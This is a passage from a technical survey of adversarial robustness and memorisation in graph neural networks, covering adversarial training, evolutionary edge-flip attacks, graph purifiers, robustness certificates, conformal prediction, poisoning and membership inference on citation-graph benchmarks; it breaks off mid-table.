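The method searches for training graphs with both high loss and high energy. At each step it changes the adjacency matrix to increase the loss, adds a constant to the singular values in the chosen range, discards the smaller ones and rebuilds the matrix. The rebuilt matrix has fractional weights, which the published algorithm does not round to whole edges. The model therefore trains on graphs that no attacker could produce by flipping edges, so the method may be closer to general data augmentation than to a simulated attack. The improvement on the clean graph is consistent with this interpretation. APPNP is the fairer test because its baseline is sound. On APPNP, the method beat ordinary adversarial training by 7.5 points under attack.

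The paper averages ten runs, but some of the clean accuracies have a standard deviation of exactly zero. Those accuracies also correspond to whole numbers of correct predictions out of 214 nodes, about a tenth of CiteSeer. The ten runs probably attacked the same trained model on the same split, in which case the reported spread does not measure how results vary between splits.

The ogbn-arxiv dataset provides a much larger test without pseudo-labels. Every training paper has a label, so self-training does not apply, and the test papers are newer than the training ones. Gosch and colleagues trained against a 5% budget.

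| Model | Training | Clean graph | LR-BCD, 1% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | Ordinary | 70.6% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 46.9% |
| APPNP | Adversarial, LR-BCD | 68.2% | 63.1% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| APPNP | Adversarial, PR-BCD | 68.2% | 62.8% | 52.6% | 44.7% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 71.9% | 63.9% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial, LR-BCD | 70.9% | 64.4% | 53.5% | 48.4% |
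| GPRGNN | Adversarial, PR-BCD | 70.3% | 63.8% | 52.7% | 44.4% |

These are the weakest results for adversarial training. With LR-BCD training, GPRGNN gained 0.4 to 1.3 points of accuracy against LR-BCD, lost a point on the clean graph, and became less accurate under PR-BCD at every budget tested. PR-BCD training lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points under a 10% PR-BCD attack, even though the training was meant to protect against that attack. APPNP gained more and was slightly more accurate than GPRGNN at the largest LR-BCD budget.

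Gosch and colleagues suspect the graph's structure is responsible, since even a 1% budget allows many edge changes and does a lot of damage. Such small gains are compatible with their earlier finding that an attacker needed twice as many changes to push GPRGNN below an MLP. An ordinary GPRGNN loses only 2.3 points when the LR-BCD budget doubles from 5% to 10%, so a gain of 2.3 points is enough to double the budget an attacker needs.

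### Certified accuracy

Robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack, so Gosch and colleagues also computed robustness certificates using sparse smoothing. This method classifies each node by majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph and derives a guarantee from the size of the majority. The table gives certified accuracy on CiteSeer, which is the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and guaranteed.

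| Model | Training | No changes | 3 added edges | 5 deleted edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| GCN | Adversarial, LR-BCD | 35.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
| SoftMedian | Ordinary | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial, LR-BCD | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial, PR-BCD | 71.2% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

The adversarially trained GPRGNNs are well ahead, but the random alterations used for smoothing favour models that make little use of edges. Each altered copy of the graph drops 60% of the existing edges and adds 1% of the missing ones. A typical CiteSeer paper therefore keeps one or two of its three or four links and gains about 21 false ones. This is why the GCN scores 38.3% before any attack, compared with 72.0% without smoothing.

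An MLP would do very well on this measure, because all copies of the graph would produce the same vote and every correct prediction would be certified. Consistent with this, PR-BCD training, which makes GPRGNN suppress information from a node's neighbours, gives the best guarantees against added edges. With four added edges on Cora, certified accuracy is 74.5% after PR-BCD training and 65.0% after LR-BCD training. The certificates confirm that the models resist edge changes on new nodes, but a high score doesn't show that they still benefit from edges. The published tables also have no entry for self-training alone, so they don't show how much adversarial training contributed.

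### Attacks by evolutionary search

All the robust accuracies above come from gradient attacks, which may be too weak. A gradient estimates the effect of each edge flip separately, but two flips that would each lower the loss can raise it when combined. EvA, the 2025 attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, avoids this problem by trying out whole sets of flips:

1. Generate 1,024 random lists of edge flips, each as long as the budget allows. Every flip involves at least one node under attack.
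2. Apply each list to the graph and measure the model's accuracy.
3. Draw lists at random in pairs, keep the more damaging list of each pair, and splice the winners together to form new lists.
4. Replace about 1% of the flips with random new ones, avoiding targets that the model already misclassifies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 500 times.

The search can therefore minimise accuracy directly. The paper's inductive tests use 10% of the nodes each for training, validation and testing, and average over five random splits. The paper gives the unlabelled remainder as 60%, which leaves 10% of the nodes unaccounted for. On Cora-ML, the training set has 281 labelled papers, twice as many as Gosch and colleagues used. The budgets also differ, so the results are not directly comparable. The next table shows accuracy on Cora-ML at a 10% budget.

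| Model | Training | LR-BCD | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 64.4% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| GCN | Adversarial, PR-BCD | 69.4% | 64.1% | 49.1% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 62.6% | 57.9% | 42.2% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial, LR-BCD | 71.3% | 66.9% | 56.6% |

EvA lowered the adversarially trained GPRGNN's accuracy by about 10 points more than PR-BCD did, so the robust accuracies in the 2023 experiments are probably too high. But adversarial training still helped under the stronger attack. It raised GPRGNN's accuracy by 14.4 points under EvA and 9.0 under PR-BCD, so the defence is unlikely to work merely by confusing gradient attacks. Training against EvA itself brought no clear further improvement. At a 5% budget, GPRGNN's accuracy under EvA was 60.9% after training against EvA, compared with 63.4% after training against LR-BCD.

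EvA is sometimes the weaker attack. On PubMed, with local budgets and a 20% global budget, it reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy to 60.5%, while LR-BCD reduced it to 54.1%. On ogbn-arxiv at a 1% budget, EvA's basic search left accuracy at 66.9%, compared with 66.3% for PR-BCD. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues divided the test nodes into groups and attacked the groups in turn, accuracy fell to 61.1%. Published gradient-attack results on ogbn-arxiv may therefore overstate robustness by several points.

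The same search can also attack certificates. On Cora-ML, changing 5% of the edges pushed the certified accuracy of an adversarially trained GPRGNN below the accuracy of an MLP, while the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. The guarantees still hold, but fewer predictions qualify for one when the certificate is computed on an already altered graph.

### Filtering false edges before classification

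Lee and Park argue that adversarial training trains one model for two conflicting goals, accuracy on the clean graph and resistance to attack. They leave the classifier unchanged and use a second model, GPR-GAE, to clean the graph before classification. To train this purifier, they add 1.5 times as many random false edges to the training graph as it has real ones, hide a fifth of all the edges and give the rest random weights. The purifier then learns to tell the real edges from the false ones. It uses several filters like GPRGNN's, each with its own learned weights for neighbours at different distances.

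At test time, the purifier gives every edge in the incoming graph a weight between 0 and 1, and repeats this up to five times on its own output. The classifier receives the weighted graph. The attacks were adaptive, with gradients that passed through the purifier as well as the classifier. These are the results on unseen Cora papers:

| Model | Clean graph | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 50% |
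|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4% | 51.2% | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| GCN with purifier | 79.4% | 74.1% | 69.7% | 61.3% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training with PR-BCD | 79.5% | 68.5% | 61.1% | 48.5% |
| GPRGNN with purifier | 81.6% | 76.4% | 70.6% | 64.2% |

The classifiers used with the purifier were trained normally on 140 labels, without pseudo-labels or simulated attacks, so substantial robustness on new nodes requires neither self-training nor adversarial training. Even a GCN, which adversarial training barely helps, did better with the purifier than the best adversarially trained GPRGNN. Under LR-BCD, both purified models also beat the 73.8% that a distilled MLP reached on new Cora papers in a different experiment, which suggests that they still benefited somewhat from the edges.

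But these attacks may understate the damage. Gradient attacks on the purifier need so much memory that PGD could not run even on CiteSeer. On ogbn-arxiv, Lee and Park could only transfer attacks, designing the edge changes against an ordinary GCN and then applying them to the purified one. At a 25% budget, the GCN kept 49.2% accuracy with the purifier and 43.1% without it, but an attack designed for a different model is a weak test. EvA would avoid the memory problem because it needs no gradients, although it would have to run the purifier for every candidate.

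The purifier may also benefit from memorisation, even in an inductive test. It trains by separating the real edges of the training graph from false ones, and all those real edges remain in the graph when the test papers are added. If it has memorised them, it can discount any false link between two training papers, as the partial wrapper does, without having learned anything about links to new papers.

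## Which threat models and guarantees the flaw affects

Memorisation can help a defence only if the defender once had clean data for whatever the attacker later changes. The common kinds of test differ in whether the defender had that data.

| Test | Clean data the defender holds | What memory alone can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Edge changes after training, transductive | The whole graph | Perfect robustness |
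| Edge changes after training, inductive | The training part of the graph | Restoring links between training nodes |
| Node injection after training, transductive | The whole graph | Perfect robustness |
| Node injection after training, inductive | The training part of the graph | Blocking attacks that reach a test node through a training node |
| Edge changes before training (poisoning) | None of the original edges | Nothing |
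| Retraining on attacked inputs that are new to the defender | Training data, but no clean test inputs | Nothing |

### Injected nodes

Node injection is even easier to undo from memory than edge changes are. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* describes the attacked adjacency matrix in blocks, which in slightly different notation are

$$A'=\begin{bmatrix}A & B\\ B^{\top} & O\end{bmatrix}$$

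Here $A$ is the clean matrix, $B$ contains the links between existing and injected nodes, and $O$ contains the links among the injected nodes. The attacker doesn't change $A$, so deleting the injected rows and columns recovers the clean graph exactly, and the model then makes the same predictions as it did on the clean graph. To do this, the defender only needs a list of the nodes that existed during training, without any of their edges.

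The KDD Cup 2020 contest was vulnerable to this trick, which is why Zheng and colleagues objected to its transductive setting. In their own benchmark, defenders train without the test nodes. The unfamiliar nodes at test time then include legitimate test nodes as well as injected ones, and defenders can't distinguish them by checking a list of training nodes. Deleting every unfamiliar node would delete the test nodes too. Restoring the stored links between training nodes doesn't help either, because an injection attack doesn't change those links. A defender that remembers the training graph could still block an injected node that reaches a test node indirectly, through a training node, but not one that links to it directly.

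A defence needs a general rule to recognise injected nodes in an inductive test, such as GNNGuard's rule of cutting links between nodes with dissimilar features. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack* found that this rule stopped almost all the damage from existing injection attacks, whose optimisation made the injected nodes less and less like their targets. The paper then changed the attacker's objective to reward similarity between each injected node and its neighbours. In inductive tests with 38 defence models on six benchmarks, attacks with the new objective got past the similarity filters and did more damage than earlier attacks. Earlier tests had overstated the filters' robustness because the attacks were not adapted to them, even though the filters did not rely on memorised test nodes.

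### What certified accuracy means

A robustness certificate is a proof about one trained model and one input graph. The proof does not depend on how the model got its parameters, so memorisation cannot invalidate it.

The certificate by Scholten and colleagues shows why. Their attacker controls a few nodes and can rewrite all of those nodes' features, but cannot change edges. The defence makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability $p_d$ and masking each node's features with probability $p_a$. A GNN classifies the target node in every copy, and the majority class wins. An attacked node can influence a vote only if its message reaches the target in that copy. Let $\Delta$ be an upper bound on the probability that at least one such message gets through, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the vote shares of the two leading classes. At worst, the attacker takes a share $\Delta$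 from the leader and gives the same share to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if

$$p_1-\Delta>p_2+\Delta$$

For example, Scholten and colleagues tested $p_d=0.31$ and $p_a=0.794$ on Cora-ML. Suppose an attacked node is two links away from the target, with only one path between them. Its message gets through if both links survive and its features stay unmasked, which has a probability of $0.69^2\times 0.206\approx 0.098$. If the leading classes have 70% and 20% of the votes, the certificate holds only if the gap of 0.5 exceeds $2\Delta$. $2\Delta$ is about 0.20 with one such node, at most 0.37 with two and at most 0.53 with three, so the certificate covers two attacked nodes but not three.

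This calculation does not depend on whether the target node was in the training graph, so the guarantee is equally sound for a node whose label the model has memorised. The wrapper that restores the clean graph would have the strongest possible certificate. Its predictions never change, so its certified accuracy would equal its clean accuracy at every budget.

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. Each certificate is a proof about one node, but the share is a measurement. Like any test score, it predicts performance on new nodes only if the test nodes played no part in training. A certified accuracy of 70% in a transductive evasion test means that the model's predictions are correct and certified for 70% of those particular nodes. A developer can compute a certificate for each new node, but the share that qualifies may be lower. The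 test can't rule this out because, as Scholten and colleagues complain, it has no separate test data.

Their main results use the certified ratio, which is the share of predictions that are guaranteed, whether or not they are correct. A model that gives every node the same class has a certified ratio of 100%, so the ratio means little without the clean accuracy beside it.

In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite the transductive flaw as a reason to test certificates inductively. They note that earlier certificates for node classification had mostly used the transductive setting. They keep all validation and test nodes out of the training graph. Their test sets contain 20% of each class on CiteSeer and Cora-ML, and 60% of the nodes on PubMed.

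Their method makes two changes to sparse smoothing, which randomly adds and deletes edges before each vote. It rewires each random copy of the graph by feature similarity before the GNN classifies it, and it discards votes in which the GNN has low confidence. The rewiring uses only node features, so it also works for new nodes. The table shows certified accuracy on CiteSeer when the noise adds 20% of the missing edges and deletes 60% of the real ones.

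| Method | No added edges | 20 added edges |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse smoothing | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| With rewiring | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| With rewiring and the confidence filter | 72.6% | 72.6% |

Plain smoothing is perfectly stable here but useless, because random guessing among six classes would score about 17%. The full method is just as stable and far more accurate. Its accuracy cannot come from memorised test nodes, but it may depend little on the citations. With this much noise, a typical CiteSeer paper keeps one or two of its real links and gains about 420 false ones. The rewiring then builds a graph in which linked papers share a class even more often than in the original (0.895 against 0.803 on the homophily measure that Lai and colleagues use). Most of the information in this rebuilt graph probably comes from the features. An MLP's certified accuracy would be equally stable, so a well-trained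 MLP is the right comparison here too.

### Label sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It outputs a set of classes for each node, and the set includes the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method uses a calibration set of nodes whose labels were not used in training, and records the model's score for each node's true class. With 99 calibration nodes, the threshold for 90% coverage is the tenth-lowest score, and the set for a test node contains every class that scores at least that high. If the score of the test node's true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, it will be among the lowest ten, and the set will omit the true class, 10% of the time.

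The assumption about the ranking is called exchangeability. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2024), in *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, explain why it holds on a fixed transductive graph. The model computes every score on the same graph, and the numbering of the nodes makes no difference to a GNN. If the calibration nodes are a random sample of the nodes outside the training set, their scores do not differ systematically from those of the test nodes. An inaccurate model still gets its 90% coverage, but with larger sets. A model that had memorised pseudo-labels for both calibration and test nodes would also keep its coverage, and its sets might be small enough to make it look better than it is.

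An attack on the test nodes breaks exchangeability, because their scores no longer resemble the clean calibration scores. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* restores the guarantee with random noise. For each node and class, the method adds noise many times and measures the pass rate, which is the share of noisy copies in which the class scores above a threshold $\tau$. In its graph experiments, calibration sets $\tau$ so that the true class has a pass rate of at least 90% for about 90% of the calibration nodes. An attacker can lower the pass rate, but a smoothing certificate limits how far. The method therefore calculates the lowest rate to which an attacker could reduce a pass rate of 90%, and accepts every class at or above it. This calculation always starts from 90%, so one certificate is enough for every test node.

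The graph experiments tested a GCN on Cora-ML, with 100 to 250 calibration nodes, against an attacker who changes a few entries of the feature matrix. In this transductive setting, the defender calibrates on the clean graph before the attack, so the calibration scores are trustworthy and the certificate only has to account for changes to the test scores.

In an inductive test, the calibration scores don't stay fixed. Suppose a calibration node's score is the average of its own value, 0.9, and its only neighbour's, 0.7. The result is 0.8. If a new node with a value of 0.2 links to it, the average falls to 0.6, although nobody has attacked anything. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski show that a threshold from before the graph grew drifts away from the correct one as more nodes arrive. Their remedy is to recompute the calibration scores on the current graph before each prediction. If nodes arrive in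 random order, the newcomers affect calibration and test nodes alike, and the guarantee holds again. (Growth models of this kind produce graphs that are either empty or much denser than real networks, so they also derive a weighted version for graphs that grow by random edges.)

Recomputing the scores is safe only if the current graph is clean. Under attack, false links can reach the calibration nodes directly or through their neighbours. If the attacker raises the calibration scores, the threshold rises and the sets lose correct classes, while lowering the scores makes the sets include more wrong classes. Keeping the old scores would prevent this tampering, but the drift would return and reduce coverage on clean data. A defender could instead try to bound the attacker's effect on every calibration score as well as on the test scores, but the threshold would then have to allow for the worst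 case in both, which would make the sets larger.

### Poisoning and the missing clean copy

In a poisoning attack, the edges are already corrupt when the defender first receives the graph. Let $\theta^*(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})$ be the parameters that result from training on an attacked graph $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}$. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})}\;\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\big(f_{\theta^*(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})}(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i,\;y_i\big)$$

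Training and prediction both use the attacked graph $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}$, so a wrapper has no clean copy to restore. The clean graph $\mathcal{G}$ only determines which attacked graphs are within the budget. Pseudo-labels don't leak clean information either, because the model that produces them was also trained on corrupt edges. The transductive setting is natural here because the owner of a corrupted catalogue wants labels for the items in that catalogue, and the test measures how well a method supplies them.

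Metattack (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) is an early example, which Zheng and colleagues class as a poisoning attack. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, like the learning rate. It computes how a small change to each entry would affect the trained model's errors, then flips the edges with the most harmful effect. A defence that keeps its accuracy on a Metattack graph may have repaired the damage or relied on the features, but it cannot have memorised the original edges.

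*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is a current transductive example with a guarantee. For structure poisoning, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the edges into $k$ groups with a hash function, which assigns each edge according to the features of its two end nodes. The attacker cannot change the features, so adding or deleting an edge affects only one group.
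2. In each group, train a first GNN on the few edges it contains, then add artificial edges between the pairs of nodes that this GNN most confidently places in the same class.
3. Train a second GNN on the enlarged graph of each group.
4. Let the $k$ second-stage models vote on the class of each test node.

Each added or deleted edge can change at most one vote. Suppose there are 800 models, and 501 vote for class A, 200 for class B and the rest for other classes. Each vote that moves from A to B cuts A's lead of 301 votes by two, so the prediction is safe against up to 150 edge changes.

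The artificial edges are necessary because the groups are sparse. Cora-ML has 7,981 citations, so each of the 800 groups has only about ten to connect 2,810 papers. Without the artificial edges, the vote on Cora-ML was less accurate than an MLP even before any attack.

To protect against false labels, the method divides the labels in the same way and fills the gaps with pseudo-labels. With 80 groups on Cora-ML, the vote reached only about 40% accuracy without pseudo-labels, compared with about 79% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. Pseudo-labels raised this to between 70% and 80%. Some pseudo-labels are for test nodes, as in the flawed evasion tests, but here that does not harm the evaluation. Each group's pseudo-labels come only from that group's own, possibly poisoned, data, and if an attack makes them wrong, the guarantee already counts that group's vote as lost.

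Poisoning tests avoid the flaw only if the clean graph stays hidden from the defence. A developer who tunes a defence on the clean version of the same graph, or trains a model of normal links on it, gives the defence information that the attack was supposed to remove. A model can also still ignore the edges, since false edges cannot mislead an MLP in training or at test time. The certificate paper therefore plots an MLP's accuracy as a baseline and discards the part of each curve that falls below it.

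Some researchers also doubt that poisoning tests are realistic. Many of these attacks must keep the poisoned graph similar to the original so that the changes are "unnoticeable". Zheng and colleagues point out that defenders can compare the two graphs only if they have the original, in which case they could train on that instead. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack* adds that a GCN can fit even random labels almost perfectly, so successful training doesn't rule out corrupt data. It also argues that the attacks can produce implausible data, such as medical papers that cite large numbers of linguistics papers. For these reasons, it prefers evasion attacks with inductive training. These are serious objections to how researchers define the attack, but they don't reintroduce the memorisation problem.

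### The case for transductive evasion tests

The transductive evasion test is arguably easier to defend for graphs that hardly change, of which there are many. Someone who wants to classify the papers in an existing database has no new nodes to worry about, so a test on held-out nodes would measure an ability they don't need.

A better reason to use the transductive setting is to compare results with earlier work. Scholten and colleagues switched to it to compare their certificate with an earlier one by Bojchevski and colleagues. The earlier method took up to 25 minutes to certify the test nodes of Cora-ML, while the new one took 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds of preparation. Memorisation doesn't affect this difference in speed. The robust conformal method and its main competitor both work on the outputs of an already trained model, so comparing their set sizes on the same GCN is also fair, even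 if both results are too optimistic for new nodes.

The test can also measure how sensitive an undefended model is to attack. An ordinary GCN trained on 140 labels, without pseudo-labels, has no memorised answers for the test nodes. If an attack lowers its accuracy by ten points, the model depends on the edges that the attack changed. Researchers can therefore rank attacks without much risk from memorisation. The risk arises when they add a defence to the same table and interpret its smaller drop in accuracy as robustness.

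A defender who has the clean graph should use it, at least to store the model's predictions before an attack.

A defender who no longer has the clean graph could still use predictions saved from it. For example, a developer might train a model for a customer whose separate copy of the database may have been altered. The developer could send the customer the predictions instead of the model. For Cora, these are 2,708 class labels, while a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units has about 23,000 weights. The customer needs the model only if the database will contain new papers or genuine changes to old ones, and a test for that purpose has to include them.

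### Defences that retrain on the attacked input

The word "transductive" also describes a separate family of defences, which update the model on the test inputs after the attacker has changed them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies these defences on images. The defender first trains a model on clean labelled images. The attacker then slightly alters a batch of new test images and gives them to the defender without labels. The defender adapts the model to this altered batch before classifying it. The defender never has clean versions of the test images, so it cannot restore them from memory.

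These defences had nevertheless looked much stronger than they were. An attack against the original model may fail simply because the defender no longer uses that model, and the attacker cannot follow a gradient through an entire retraining procedure. Chen, Wu and colleagues instead let the attacker rehearse the defence:

1. Alter the test images so that they fool the original model.
2. Run the defender's update on the altered images to obtain a new model.
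3. Alter the clean test images again, this time to fool all the models obtained so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the most damaging set of images.

The attacker knows the update procedure but not the random numbers the defender will use. Altered images that fool a series of simulated models are likely to fool the defender's model too.

This attack broke several published defences. One of them, runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), retrains the model for each test image on the most similar examples from an adversarial training set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, RMC with an ordinary starting model had 94.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong attack designed for fixed models, but about 8% under the rehearsed attack. With an adversarially trained starting model, its accuracy was 39.6% under the rehearsed attack, lower than the 44.3% that the same model scored under AutoAttack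 without adaptation.

Defensive entropy minimisation (DENT) adjusts a small part of an adversarially trained network to make its predictions on the test batch more confident. Its developers had reported gains of more than 20 percentage points over adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues' attacks reduced these gains to less than three points. For this defence, a simpler attack on the original model worked about as well as the rehearsed attack once they had changed the simpler attack's loss function to favour confident mistakes.

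URejectron is meant to refuse to classify suspicious inputs. On images of traffic signs, it accepted images altered by a different attack from the one in its original tests, and it rejected harmless images that were slightly brighter than normal.

One defence, transductive adversarial training, remained effective. The defender trains a new model from scratch for each test batch, using fresh random numbers that the attacker cannot know. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 45.3% to 54.1% under the strongest attack in the study, even though the attacker had prepared using ten separately trained models. The result is only as reliable as the attacks used to test it, and the defence requires a full run of adversarial training for every batch.

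If a defender retrains on the attacked graph after an evasion attack and has discarded the earlier data, the attack becomes a poisoning attack. A defender who still has the graph from before the attack can restore it, with or without retraining.

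## Measuring memorisation in graph neural networks

Robust accuracy cannot show whether a model recalls stored answers or applies a rule that makes little use of edges. A more direct test compares models trained with a particular label to models trained without it.

### Leave-one-out memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave this comparison a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a training procedure, $S$ a set of labelled examples, and $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$. The memorisation score of example $i$ is

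$$\mathrm{mem}(\mathcal{T},S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim\mathcal{T}(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim\mathcal{T}(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. The label $y_i$ is the one given in the training set, even if it is wrong.

Suppose a paper has the label "theory" but mostly uses the vocabulary of genetics, and 19 of 20 models trained with its label predict "theory", compared with 6 of 20 trained without it. Its memorisation score is $0.95-0.30=0.65$. For a typical genetics paper, the counts might be 20 and 19, giving a score of 0.05. Models trained with these labels predict both almost perfectly, but only the first paper's label had to be memorised. Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold for calling a label memorised.

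The average score over all examples and random training sets equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. The individual scores distinguish cases that the average cannot, because a gap of 10 points could come from fully memorising a tenth of the labels or from slightly memorising all of them.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that computing the scores exactly for a dataset of 50,000 examples would need millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it, so each model contributed to the score of every example. They also tried retraining only the last layer of a network, which takes much less computation, but this failed completely to detect memorised examples.

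### NCMemo

Leaving out an example is more complicated when the examples are connected. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) points out that deleting a training node removes its term from the loss and also its edges from the graph, which changes what its neighbours receive.

Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks*, adapted Feldman's measure to node classification and called the result NCMemo. Their formula removes a node from the list of labelled examples, which is separate from the graph. The node and its edges therefore presumably stay in place, and only the label goes. They also replace the share of correct predictions with the probability that the model gives to the node's label. To avoid retraining for every node, they test many nodes at once:

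1. Put 60% of the nodes in the training set and divide them at random into shared nodes (half), candidate nodes (a quarter) and independent nodes (a quarter). An appendix gives the division as 80%, 10% and 10%.
2. Train model $f$ on the shared and candidate nodes.
3. Train model $g$ on the shared and independent nodes, so that it has as many labels as $f$.
4. For each candidate, subtract the probability that $g$ gives to its label from the probability that $f$ gives to it.
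5. Report the memorisation rate, which is the share of candidates with a score above 0.5.

This shortcut makes individual scores less reliable. If a candidate's neighbours are also candidates, $g$ lacks their labels too, which may explain part of the difference. Feldman and Zhang's method averages out such effects over thousands of random subsets, but Jamadandi and colleagues averaged over only three random seeds.

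The first experiments tested a three-layer GCN on synthetic graphs of 1,490 nodes with features from Cora. The graphs differ in homophily, the share of edges that link nodes of the same class.

| Homophily | Test accuracy | Average score | Memorisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 14.6% | 0.71 | 83.6% |
| 0.3 | 33.3% | 0.56 | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | 63.3% | 0.41 | 46.0% |
| 0.7 | 77.3% | 0.26 | 26.0% |
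| 1.0 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.0% |

Memorisation falls steadily as neighbours' labels agree more. Much of this follows from the definition of memorisation. If a model fits its training labels almost perfectly, its average memorisation score should be close to its test error, which falls from 85% to 0% in the table. The GCN memorises most where it has not learned a rule that works for other nodes.

Jamadandi and colleagues explain the failure with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how much a training step on one node changes the prediction for another. During training, this matrix becomes more like the adjacency matrix, even when the edges are misleading. An ideal kernel would connect nodes of the same class. The similarity between two matrices can be measured as an angle. If the adjacency matrix is 80° from the ideal kernel and the learned kernel is within 20° of the adjacency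 matrix, the learned kernel is at least 60° from the ideal. The model can still reduce its training loss, but only by fitting labels one by one.

Adversarial training may create the conditions in which a GNN memorises most, because an attack with a 100% budget that only adds edges between classes doubles the number of edges and halves the homophily. However, a GPRGNN can also respond by ignoring the edges.

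The team then measured memorisation rates on nine real graphs. Three are citation graphs with high homophily. The other six, which have low homophily, are three small networks of university web pages, two Wikipedia networks and a network of actors.

| Graph | GCN | GATv2 | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 9.7% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| CiteSeer | 28.4% | 26.3% | 24.3% |
| PubMed | 8.1% | 12.9% | 9.4% |
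| Cornell | 36.5% | 39.0% | 35.0% |
| Texas | 31.1% | 35.4% | 33.0% |
| Wisconsin | 29.2% | 32.0% | 30.1% |
| Chameleon | 52.9% | 50.3% | 46.0% |
| Squirrel | 53.6% | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| Actor | 38.3% | 35.9% | 37.0% |

The general pattern holds, but homophily is not the only influence, since the GCN's rate on CiteSeer is almost the same as on Wisconsin. On four larger graphs with high homophily, including ogbn-arxiv, the rates were below 1%. (The PubMed result is doubtful. The paper explains an infinite effect size there by saying that at most one node was memorised, but 8.1% of its candidates would be about 240 nodes.)

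To explain why a model memorises some nodes and not others, Jamadandi and colleagues introduced the Label Disagreement Score. For node $v$, let $N_k(v)$ be the $k$ training nodes with the most similar features, whether or not they have links to $v$. The score is the share of them with a different label:

$$\mathrm{LDS}_k(v)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{u\in N_k(v)}\mathbb{1}[y_u\ne y_v]$$

They use $k=3$, so a theory paper whose closest matches are two genetics papers and one theory paper scores 2/3. With a GCN on Cora, memorised nodes averaged 0.80 and the other candidates 0.58. The averages were 0.80 and 0.62 on CiteSeer, 0.84 and 0.74 on Chameleon, and 0.86 and 0.77 on Squirrel. Memorised nodes therefore tend to have features that suggest the wrong class. The score is less useful on Actor, where the averages were 0.78 and 0.76.

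### Membership inference

Memorisation can also reveal which nodes a model trained on. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses the model's outputs to guess whether a node was in the training set. Jamadandi and colleagues ran such an attack on their synthetic graphs and measured its AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training node above a random node from outside the training set. The AUC was 0.936 when homophily was 0 but 0.538, close to guessing, when homophily was 1.

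*Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla, January 2026) examines how the choice of training nodes and edges affects the risk of membership inference. The study covers GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE on Cora, Chameleon and PubMed in the inductive setting, with 10% or 50% of the nodes used for training. The attacker is a small MLP that receives each node's predicted probabilities and loss. It is trained on a sample of nodes whose membership is known, which gives it more information than an attacker would usually have.

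Khosla selects training nodes in two ways. A random split draws them uniformly and keeps only the edges among them. A snowball split starts with ten nodes per class and repeatedly adds up to three neighbours of each node, as a contact-tracing study might. Snowball splits favour well-connected nodes and cover the graph less evenly. On Cora with 10% of the nodes in training, the training graph averaged 1.68 links per node with snowball splits and 0.32 with random splits, but the GCN's test accuracy was lower with snowball splits (70.6% against 77.8%).

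Membership advantage measures the risk. It is the share of training nodes that the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of other nodes that it wrongly flags as training nodes, at the best threshold. An attacker who flags 90% of training nodes and 15% of the others has an advantage of 0.75. Snowball splits usually gave a higher advantage than random ones, but for the GCN on Cora with 10% of the nodes in training, the advantage was 0.70 with snowball splits and 0.86 with random ones when the attacker knew the membership of half the nodes.

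Khosla also varied the edges the trained model could use when making predictions. The model received either separate training and test graphs, the full graph including edges between training and test nodes, or no edges. The table shows two GCN experiments. The accuracy gap is the drop from training to test accuracy, as a percentage of training accuracy.

| Experiment | Edges at inference | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap | Membership advantage |
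|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random, 10% | Separate graphs | 77.8% | 21.2% | 0.86 |
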